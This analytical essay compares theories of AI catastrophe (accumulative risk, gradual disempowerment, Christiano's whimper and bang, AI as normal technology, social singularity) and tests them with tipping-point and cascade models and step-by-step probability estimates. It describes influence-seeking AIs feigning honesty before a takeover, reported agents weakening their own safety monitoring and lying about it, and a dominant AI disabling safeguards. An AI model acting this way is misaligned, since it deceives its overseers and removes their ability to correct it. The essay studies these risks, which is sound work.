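| Source of the disturbance | One superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local trouble |
| Spread | Quickly through almost every system, because the AI can reach them all | Through particular groups of connected systems |
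| Development | Speeds up in one direction, with nothing to hold it back | Builds up as disruptions make one another worse |

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the story, by 2040, convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack internet-connected refrigerators and mirrors and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

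Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot. After years of disinformation, they don't trust anyone who tries to restore order. Once-minor faults in AI systems now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This story contains no superintelligence, but someone living through its end would find it hard to distinguish from the sudden scenario. The blackout does so much damage because society has already lost the trust, savings and cooperation that would have helped it recover.

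It is less clear how much of the collapse comes from that slow weakening. Kasirzadeh argues that once society is fragile enough, even a modest shock could bring it down, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy society. A story that ended with one ordinary blackout would illustrate the mechanism better, though fewer readers might believe it.

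The first of two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity going extinct or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilization, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains why a collapse could spread around the world, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from COVID-19, and the connections that spread the disease also carried the vaccines. Kasirzadeh therefore leaves the fifth step of the sudden scenario, in which recovery fails, as incomplete as the stories about superintelligence did.

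The second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it is realistic and shows where to look for early warnings. Kasirzadeh also calls for simulations to test the hypothesis. That is a good reason to do the research, but until somebody names the thresholds, almost any bad news can count as another harm building up. Even good news might not count against the hypothesis, since it allows for temporary recoveries.

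Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares the two kinds of risk to nuclear war and financial crises. Nuclear war is decisive because a few people control the weapons and could start it deliberately. A financial crisis is accumulative. In her example, banks kept less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble did not lead to stricter rules. Eventually reserves were so low that a shock could spread through the whole system.

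On this view, accidents are poor warnings of accumulative risk, because a system that is still robust absorbs them. Vredenburgh recommends testing the system's resilience directly. Central banks do this with stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could meet its obligations after a sudden shock. Nobody yet has a good equivalent for a society that depends on AI.

Caution also tends to fail when people decide one case at a time. Vredenburgh points out that each new use of AI may add very little risk and bring an obvious benefit. Suppose that each of a thousand such decisions adds an independent 0.1 percent chance of disaster. A regulator who considered them separately might reasonably approve every one, but together they would carry a 63 percent chance.

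### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any trigger and without any AI plotting against them. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems cannot run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

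The economy is the simplest case. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, and about 60 percent of output goes to workers as pay. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose their wages, and companies have less reason to make things for them.

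Competition pushes companies to rely more on AI even if their managers dislike it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose to one that moves faster by letting AI decide. Young people have less reason to train for jobs they expect machines to take, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers gives employers another reason to buy machines.

Several years of rising wages would not refute Kulveit and colleagues' account. Their paper includes a simplified model in which AI takes over one task after another, and wages rise at first but collapse before AI has taken over the last task.

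Governments also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its cities with machines would need its citizens even less, and it would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

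In culture, the protection has been that ideas needed people to believe them and pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, read and repeat ideas without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

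Rescuing one system can put more strain on another, which makes it harder for a healthy government to correct a bad economy, or for a healthy culture to correct a bad government. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If the state restricts manipulative AI content, it gains power over what people see and believe. If voters get more power to restrain the state, anyone who can manipulate voters becomes more powerful too.

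Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. An example with invented figures shows how the first could hide the second. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people spend 70 of them. Years later it produces 1,000, but people's share has fallen to 14 percent. They now spend 140 units, so they are twice as rich. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy fivefold, people could afford less than half as much land or energy as before, though entertainment might cost almost nothing.

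Oil states show that a government can neglect citizens it does not need, but the effect is not inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, yet politicians court them. A defender of the theory could answer that Norway still needs its workers, and that pensioners live in a society built around people who work. That seems fair, but it also means that no existing country can really test it.

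The claim that the loss would be irreversible depends on people being unable to act once they noticed it. Kulveit and colleagues expect leaders who resist the pressure to lose out to those who give in, which is plausible when countries and companies compete without limits. It is less plausible if they can agree on limits, or if a country can be somewhat less efficient without losing out.

Even if the whole argument is right, "collapse" is a poor word for what it describes. Shops could stay full and streets safe for decades after people had lost any real say. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction could plausibly follow, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources, but they give no reason to expect it to be sudden. They suggest tracking the process by measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI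 makes, and how much popular culture people still create.

### Getting what can be measured

An earlier essay, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), connects two kinds of AI failure, a slow decline it calls "going out with a whimper" and a sudden break it calls "going out with a bang."

The whimper comes from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error helps much less in working out whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants, because no quick result shows the answer. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so people's ability to reach easily measured goals improves faster than their ability to reach the others.

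Institutions already rely on measurable substitutes for what they want. Police forces count reported crimes, companies count profits, and politicians watch opinion polls. Christiano expects powerful AI to improve these numbers in ways that defeat their purpose. A police force could reduce complaints by suppressing them, and a company could raise profits by manipulating its customers and regulators. People would notice some of this and correct the measures, but eventually the corrections would become too complicated for people, who would hand that job to AI too.

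There may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and experts would reasonably disagree about whether the new system was worse than the old one.

The bang comes from AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Developers train AI by keeping whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence will perform well, because good performance earns it trust and wider use. If people trust only the systems that seem honest, they also reward those best at seeming honest. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn again, but spread over many systems that don't need a common plan. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but thought it very plausible that it would by default.

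AI systems that seek influence would be useful and well behaved for as long as that brought them more influence. Meanwhile, society would come to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack would make a few systems fail, pushing others into conditions they had never encountered in training. The influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from taking control than from cooperating. People could also lose control quietly, as when a general gives an order and nothing happens.

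Unlike the MISTER story, this account explains why recovery would fail. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but after this one they would share the world with capable AI systems that wanted to keep control and that nobody could remove.

Christiano also suggests that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones before one they cannot survive. A few years without serious failures could therefore mean that AI is safe, or only that engineers have been catching its mistakes while people came to depend on it more.

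Takeoff speed partly determines which story applies. Christiano's version requires years of widespread AI use. If takeoff is faster, he expects the same problems to arise inside a single laboratory, and the result to be closer to the familiar story of one AI surprising its makers.

### Slow adoption as a reason for doubt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with all of these forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity. They expect its effects on the economy and society to be enormous but to take decades, with people and organizations mostly in control throughout. They also reject superintelligence, as people usually describe it, as an incoherent idea.

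In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides progress into four stages. Somebody invents a method, such as the large language model. Somebody else turns it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users then learn what they can do with it, and finally organizations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage takes time, and better AI cannot remove all the delays, because many of them lie outside the technology. *Lab vs. Life* compares this view with *AI 2027* and finds that they differ over where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect research to depend on repeated lessons from real use.

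Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn against confusing the release of a product with its use. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. When members of the *AI 2027* group asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025.

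At the end of 2026, that answer looks good for some parts of life and bad for others. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users, but Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that this figure does not show how much people rely on the product. Music is a clearer case. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that entirely AI-made tracks make up more than half of uploads to the streaming service on peak days, but only 1 to 3 percent of listening. In medicine, Utah let an AI issue new acne prescriptions in October 2026. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, and that the checks loosen only in stages.

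Software has changed much faster. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. A company can test a program in minutes without a licence, so this speed fits the theory that outside obstacles determine how quickly AI is adopted. But the software industry also makes AI, so adoption is fastest where it matters most for takeoff.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR's study of Anthropic has since made that judgement hard to defend, even though AI does not yet do all the research. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. Their main answer is that an AI redesigning itself would still face slow institutions and scarce real-world experience.

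Slow institutions offer less protection against a takeover than against unemployment, because a takeover does not require widespread adoption of AI. In *AI 2027*, the AIs win through one company, two governments and their armed forces, and adoption elsewhere makes no difference. Armies and AI companies face strong competition, so they may be among the first to hand over control to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for slow adoption and for safety separately. On safety, they argue that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that this doesn't look especially hard. They make a third argument about misuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* recommends spreading many defences across society, because restricting who may have the technology depends on a single chokepoint. Since these arguments are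 separate, a reader can agree that offices will adopt AI slowly and still expect a sudden catastrophe.

Recent incidents give some evidence about control. By mid-October 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving. ABC News reported two others in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. People found these problems and none became a catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Christiano would expect the same at this stage, and an AI that interferes with its own monitoring makes control look harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested.

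The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that adoption will be slow, that progress has fixed speed limits, and that control is enough without good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt there is much middle ground, and say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about the whole picture and not just a few details.

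### Would people put up with it?

Slow change gives people time to object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit's group for imagining societies that slide towards ruin with almost no resistance. In these accounts, each harm strengthens the next. Jedlička says they leave out *negative feedback*, in which growing harm provokes a reaction that slows it down.

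A simple model shows how much opposition could slow the loss of jobs to AI. Suppose AI has taken 2 percent of jobs, and the number it has taken grows by 40 percent a year. After ten years it would have taken about 58 percent. Now suppose that each percentage point of jobs lost provokes enough strikes, laws and boycotts to cut that growth rate by 2 percentage points. After ten years AI would have taken about 17 percent of jobs, and its share would level off at 20 percent.

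The numbers are invented, but they make the disagreement clearer. Jedlička expects strong opposition, while Kulveit and colleagues expect opposition to weaken as people lose money, jobs and political influence. If the opposition were only half as strong, job losses would level off at 40 percent. If it disappeared, nothing in the model would stop them.

Jedlička offers several reasons to expect people to react against AI. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for rules about AI. Many of the workers now at risk of losing their jobs are highly skilled professionals, who may organize better than weavers could. Some people will depend on AI for their income or grow attached to AI companions, and others will resent this, so a society could split into supporters and opponents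 of AI.

Countries will probably also react differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union's social protections might soften job losses, and that China's government could control both AI and public discussion of it more tightly than the United States does. Such differences make one smooth, worldwide loss of influence less likely.

The criticism is useful but somewhat unfair. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and explain why an AI-run police force might prevent it. Christiano, whom Jedlička does not single out, expects popular movements for reform and even whole countries that slow down, but thinks those countries would fall behind. These writers have considered resistance and expect it to fail, but that expectation needs evidence. Jedlička's own examples don't settle the question,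 because the machine-breakers lost.

In the most original part of the paper, Jedlička suggests that the expectation of superintelligence could cause a sudden break in society before any superintelligence exists, and calls this a *social singularity*. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail in a similar way, because frightened customers withdraw their money. The reaction would have to go beyond protest or delay and change how AI develops. It could stop superintelligence from ever arriving, or it could speed up the race. An extreme example would be a government bombing a rival's data centres because it feared a machine nobody had yet built.

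The events of 2026 include plenty of resistance but no break of this size. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it has not become law. In November, nonprofits sued five developers to halt work on the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

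Jedlička gives no date or probability for such a break and admits that upheavals are very hard to predict. Governments might suppress a revolt and become stronger. Events might also follow the gradual accounts for years until unrest broke out without warning. The idea is therefore hard to test, but unlike the other accounts, it describes how *people* could cause the sudden break.

### If superintelligence arrives first

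The opposite criticism is that the gradual accounts describe processes too slow to matter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers gradual disempowerment a major danger with no good solution in sight, but thinks things could go wrong earlier, faster and more dramatically. If the first superintelligence has hostile goals, people may never reach the stage of slowly losing influence.

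The strength of this criticism depends on timing. If gradual disempowerment would take 15 years, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that a superintelligence takes over first, disempowerment has only about a 4 percent chance of finishing. If the yearly chance of takeover is 2 percent, that rises to about 74 percent. People who accept the AI Futures Project's latest dates will therefore worry mostly about takeover, while people who expect decades of ordinary progress will worry more about disempowerment.

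But the slow process can matter before it finishes. Five years of handing decisions to AI could give a later superintelligence the trusted positions it needs, and five years of disinformation could leave governments unable to agree on a response. A successful takeoff would not remove the danger either. If engineers managed to give every AI exactly the goals its owner wanted, people would escape the hostile superintelligence, but companies and governments would have obedient machines that could replace almost everyone. Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument from this situation.

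Few of these accounts give dates. Most of the predictions in the table follow from the mechanism each account describes. The last column gives the kind of evidence that would make the account less believable.

| Account | What to expect in the next few years | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover, as in *AI 2027* | AI research speeds up sharply and some AIs hide their aims, while daily life looks fairly normal | The speed-up fades, or people reliably find and correct hidden aims |
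| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Cyberattacks, fakes and economic shocks become more common, and each takes longer to recover from | Societies recover from new shocks as quickly as from earlier ones |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Output grows and wages may rise, but AI makes more of the important decisions and labour's share of income starts to fall | AI does much more of the work, but people keep their share of income and their influence |
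| *What failure looks like* (Christiano) | Official measures improve more than the things they stand for, and automated systems sometimes fail in ways people can still fix | Independent checks keep finding that AI systems do what people intended |
| AI as normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Inventions come quickly, but most workplaces and laws change slowly | Hospitals, courts or armies hand whole jobs to AI within a few years |
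| Social singularity (Jedlička) | Strikes, bans and protest movements grow, countries go different ways, and politics may change abruptly | AI spreads at a similar pace everywhere with little organized opposition |

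## Check whether slow damage could end in sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh and Christiano both describe years of slow damage that end in a sudden break. Such breaks happen in nature. A shallow lake can take in fertilizer from nearby farms for decades and stay clear, then turn murky when slightly more runs in. Going back to the earlier amount of fertilizer often doesn't clear the water, because too little light now reaches the plants that used to keep it clear. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes similar shifts in coral reefs, forests and grasslands. The level of stress at which the shift happens is called a *tipping point*.

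A gradual cause can therefore have an abrupt effect. It is harder to tell whether a whole society could behave like the lake.

### The simplest model of a tipping point

Let *x* be how well a society functions, and let *h* be the support it receives minus the stress on it. The simplest model with a tipping point is:

d*x*/d*t* = *h* + *x* − *x*³

The left side is how fast *x* changes. The middle term on the right makes success and failure reinforce themselves, because a society has to work well to pay the engineers and teachers who keep it working. The last term stops *x* from growing or shrinking forever.

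When *h* is 0, *x* can settle in a good state at 1 or a bad state at −1, with a threshold halfway between them. A society above the threshold climbs back to the good state, and one below it slides to the bad state. As *h* falls, the good state gets worse and the threshold rises, until they meet when *h* is about −0.385. Below that value the good state no longer exists, and *x* falls to about −1.16.

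After the fall, even raising *h* back to 0 does not restore the good state, because the bad state is still stable at that value. *h* would have to rise above +0.385, which is much more support than the society needed before the collapse.

Near the good state, a society recovers from small shocks at a rate of 3*x*² − 1. In the table, one unit of model time stands for a year.

| *h* | Good state (*x*) | Recovery rate | Time to repair half the damage from a small shock | Sudden drop in *x* needed to cause collapse |
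|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 months | 1.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 10 months | 0.45 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 3.7 years | 0.11 |

Someone who watched only *x* would see it fall from 1 to 0.63 and might think things were worse but tolerable. Meanwhile, the shock needed to make the society collapse would have shrunk by almost 90%.

"Abrupt" in this model means that a small change in *h* has a large effect, though the effect may take a long time. If *h* falls from −0.38 to −0.39 and stays there, *x* takes about 23 years to fall from 0.63 to 0.3, then three more to reach −1. For roughly the first 16 years, returning *h* to −0.38 would still prevent the collapse. If *h* falls to −0.6 instead, the whole decline takes about three years.

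### Slower recovery as a warning

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) compares a stable system to a ball at the bottom of a well. If the sides are steep, the ball rolls back quickly after a push. As stress grows, the sides get shallower and the ball returns more slowly. At the tipping point, the side gives way and the ball rolls off somewhere else.

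Spare capacity helps a society recover quickly from shocks. A power company with idle crews can repair storm damage within days. If ordinary faults already take up all the crews' time, damage from the same storm lasts for months, even though the power supply seemed normal the day before. Slower recovery can therefore reveal a danger that doesn't show up in the usual figures.

Researchers can look for this slowing even without a clear shock from which to measure recovery. A system that recovers slowly carries more of each disturbance into the next year, so successive years look more alike and the swings get larger. In the model, the correlation between one year and the next rises from 0.14 when *h* is 0 to 0.83 when *h* is −0.38.

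A sudden blow from outside gives no such sign, because the sides of the well don't get shallower before someone kicks the ball. An AI secretly preparing an attack would be this kind of threat. If countries kept recovering quickly from storms and bank failures, that would be evidence against a slow approach to a tipping point, but not against a hidden attack.

### When one system brings down another

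The model treats society as a single system, but a modern country has many systems that depend on each other. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani et al., 2009) works out what happens when parts of two such networks fail.

In their model, each power station is paired with one computer, and each needs the other to work. Some stations fail at random, so their computers fail too. Any station or computer cut off from the main body of its own network also fails, along with its partner in the other network. This continues until no more failures follow or no large part of either network still works.

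For randomly connected networks whose parts average *k* links each, both networks collapse if the share that survives the first failure is below 2.455/*k*. A single network collapses only if that share is below 1/*k*. The table gives the initial loss that would destroy each.

| Average links per part | Single network | Two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 39% |
| 3 | 67% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 2% |

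With four links per part, it takes the random loss of 39 percent of all power stations to trigger a sudden collapse, and that loss would be an enormous disaster in itself. With 2.5 links per part, losing 2 percent is enough. Slow damage could therefore make a sudden collapse possible by removing spare connections, such as when a company closes a backup line to save money.

The final collapse is also abrupt. With four links per part, about 31 percent of the parts still work together just above the threshold, but almost none do just below it.

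Real networks have protections that this model leaves out. A hospital with a diesel generator can run for a while without the grid, and crews repair some lines while others are failing. The model counts the stages of a cascade but doesn't include how long each one takes, so it can't show whether the collapse would take seconds or months.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. The Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent at its lowest point. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that markets were already nervous when a fund manager's computer program began selling E-Minis, contracts whose value follows a broad index of American shares. The program sold about 35,000 of them between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. In those 13 minutes, long-term investors as a group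 sold about 80,000 and bought only about 50,000.

By 2:45, offers to buy the largest fund that follows the same index had also fallen to a quarter of their morning level. Before the steepest part of the fall in prices, the market had already lost much of its ability to absorb a large sale.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's safety system automatically paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds, which stopped the fall. Buyers then returned, and prices began to recover. The staff of the two American market regulators explained, in a passage reprinted in *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010), that a pause gives traders time to think again and algorithms time to reset. The selling program kept running until 2:51, so the pause worked without anyone turning off the program. Individual shares had a second crisis. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that regulators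 then introduced a five-minute halt for any share that moved 10 percent in five minutes.

The crash is good evidence that connected automatic systems can fail faster than people can respond. But the market recovered the same afternoon instead of settling in a new low state, so the crash is weak evidence for permanent collapse. The market also had an advantage that most of society lacks, because an exchange can stop for five seconds with almost no harm, while a country can't pause its water supply or hospitals to work out what went wrong.

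### From lakes and markets to societies

There is no agreed way to measure *x* for a whole society. Income, life expectancy and trust in government can move in different directions, and a country might recover more slowly from floods but faster from epidemics. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that AI capability and people's capacity to control it have no agreed scale either, so nobody can yet measure the gap between them.

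In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a narrower measure. For each kind of decision, they ask which groups could settle it by acting together, how large the smallest such group is, and how many of its members are human. The decline they describe ends with one small group deciding everything. Their most practical advice is to test whether an organization could return decisions to people if it had to. This would measure recovery directly, but only inside one organization.

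Even with a good measure, the warning signals can mislead. Dakos and colleagues reviewed two decades of real cases and found that most of the signals performed well. But researchers often test these methods on systems they already know have tipped, which is easier than predicting the next collapse. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* found the signals to be of limited use even in lakes, which are much simpler than countries.

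False alarms are common, and Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify whole classes of systems that always show the signals but never tip. The signals can also miss a real change. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* reports that most indicators fell before Europe's second wave, although the theory predicted a rise. Simulations suggested that the second wave began before the countries had settled down after the first. AI could cause the same problem if it changed society again every year. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes stress that even a correct signal does not show when the change will come.

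The model also leaves out people's response to the decline. Jedlička criticizes gradual accounts of AI risk for a similar omission, and a small change to the equation shows how much it can matter. Suppose people add 0.1 of support for every 0.1 that *x* drops below 1. Then:

d*x*/d*t* = *h* + (1 − *x*) + *x* − *x*³ = *h* + 1 − *x*³

The reinforcing term cancels out and the tipping point disappears. With *h* at −0.6, which would have caused a collapse before, *x* settles at about 0.74. Whether a society has a tipping point can therefore depend on how strongly and quickly people respond, which nobody has measured for AI.

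### What the simulations have tested

No published simulation appears to show accumulating AI harms bringing down a whole society. Recent models cover parts of the problem.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) simulated the loss of skill among 100 people who learn by practising, forget when they hand work to AI, and hand over more as AI gets better and others do the same. Skill and AI ability were both scored from 0 to 1. Average skill ended at 0.594 when AI ability was 0.85, but at 0.162 when AI ability was 0.90. Making people do a fifth of their tasks without AI almost doubled average final skill at the 0.90 level.

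Park and colleagues cite a study of experienced doctors who used AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. After 12 weeks, the doctors' detection rate without AI had fallen by 21 percent. This is evidence for the rate of forgetting but not for the sharp threshold, which Park and colleagues call a hypothesis. They roughly estimate from test scores that GPT-4 reached the threshold in 2023. If they are right, skills should already be declining steeply wherever people rely heavily on AI, which researchers could check.

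*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models public institutions that hand decisions to AI and lose the ability to challenge it. In the simulation, the loss became irreversible after about 18 years, or about 25 with standard safeguards. These figures deserve little weight, because the main equation lets human capacity shrink but never grow, so the simulation assumes the decline it is meant to explain. Even with that assumption, it produces steady erosion rather than sudden collapse.

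Other models differ in the shape of the decline they produce. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) includes a threshold below which skill collapses, while in *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), knowledge falls steadily as people depend more on AI. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) get a smooth decline, a sudden loss or repeated cycles from the same equations, depending on the numbers they put in. They also allow for AI improving human thinking and call irreversible decline an open question.

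A modeller can thus produce either a slow or a sudden decline by choosing suitable equations. The claim that accumulated AI harms would push society past a tipping point remains untested.

### What a dominant AI would change

Cascade models usually start with random failures. If each of 1,000 power stations had an independent 5 percent chance of failing on a given day, about 50 would fail, and the chance of losing 390, the 39 percent threshold, would be practically zero. But if 400 of them ran on the same AI model, one flaw could stop all 400 at once and exceed the threshold without any hostile intent. An expert on food and water security quoted in *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, similarly says that relying too much on any one farming technique reduces resilience, which depends on having different crops and methods to fall back on.

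A dominant AI might also control the safeguards that could stop a collapse. During the flash crash, the exchange could pause trading because the selling program did not control the exchange. If one AI ran the trading programs, the exchange, the power grid and the emergency services, it could prevent such a pause or stop making repairs.

In the modified equation, with *h* at −0.6 and people's response in place, *x* stays at 0.74 and small shocks fade almost as fast as they do in the healthy society in the first table. If the AI then withdrew the response, *x* would fall to −1 in less than four years. The AI could cause this fall without attacking anyone. Recovery from shocks would have slowed too little beforehand to give much warning, because the repairs had been working well.

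A dominant AI whose goals included society's survival could instead detect a failing bank or power line sooner than any government and send help before the damage spread. Such concentrated control could make small breakdowns rarer, but it could also make it easier to cause a total breakdown.

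## Put probabilities on the steps and choose the evidence that would change them

The sudden scenario comes true only if all five of its steps happen. To estimate the chance of that, a forecaster gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened, and then multiplies:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1 to 3) × P(5, given 1 to 4)

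If each of the five steps has a probability of 50 percent, the combined probability is about 3 percent. If the first is 50 percent and the other four are 80 percent, it is about 20 percent. Two people who chose these figures would agree that superintelligence has a 50 percent chance, but their estimates of the risk would differ more than sixfold.

Each estimate has to take account of the condition after "given". For the fifth step, the forecaster has to estimate how well countries would recover from a disaster that an unbeatable AI had started and might still be continuing, so their usual record of recovering from disasters is not enough.

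The total also includes slow catastrophes, unless one of the steps specifies a speed. If the total is 20 percent, and the damage would spread within a year in a quarter of those cases, the chance of a *sudden* catastrophe is 5 percent. Routes to catastrophe that don't require an unbeatable AI, such as a war between frightened governments, need separate estimates.

### Steps that share a cause

The commonest mistake is to estimate each step on its own and multiply as if the steps were independent. Suppose a forecaster does not know whether advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of the last four steps has a 90 percent chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. The forecaster considers the two cases equally likely, so each step seems to have a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the four gives about 6 percent. The correct calculation keeps the cases apart:

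0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33 percent

Almost all the risk comes from the case in which AI is hard to control. Anyone who had seen the first three of these steps happen would be nearly certain that AI is hard to control, and should give the last step a probability of about 90 percent.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people who estimate an event's probability by breaking it into many stages usually get a figure that is far too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate, gave each a 50 percent chance, and put Trump's overall chance at 2 percent. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. On Silver's figures, Trump had a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74 percent.

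Yudkowsky blames three errors for estimates that come out too low when people multiply the probabilities of many stages. When people estimate a later stage, they forget to assume that the earlier ones have happened, or they assume it but change their minds less than they would if they saw it happen. They overlook other ways to reach the same result. They also avoid probabilities near 100 percent, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by adding stages. For example, ten stages at 80 percent each have a combined probability of only 11 percent.

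One election can't settle the matter, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. A commenter who had taken part in a forecasting tournament recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. Others disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets a critic dismiss an estimate without finding the mistake in it. The errors Yudkowsky describes are real, but they are reasons to choose the figures more carefully, which is feasible with only five steps.

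Ignoring the steps is no safer. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, describes a choice between three bets:

- Drawing one red marble from a bag that is half red.
- Drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 percent red.
- Drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10 percent red.

People most often prefer the bet on seven reds in a row, which has the worst odds at 48 percent, and least often prefer the last bet, which has the best at 52 percent. So people who judge a chain as a whole tend to think it more likely than it is. Knowing statistics may not prevent the related mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than a simpler one that includes it. According to Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that statistical sophistication made little difference.

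The marbles also suggest that people underrate a danger that could arrive by any of several routes. But a list of routes can be padded as easily as a list of stages. Ten independent routes at 2 percent each give a total of about 18 percent, while ten at 0.2 percent each give about 2 percent. Few people could tell a 2 percent chance from a 0.2 percent chance by intuition.

### Carlsmith's six steps

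The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in a report on power-seeking AI, which circulated in 2021 and came out as a paper in 2022. His estimate covers the period up to 2070.

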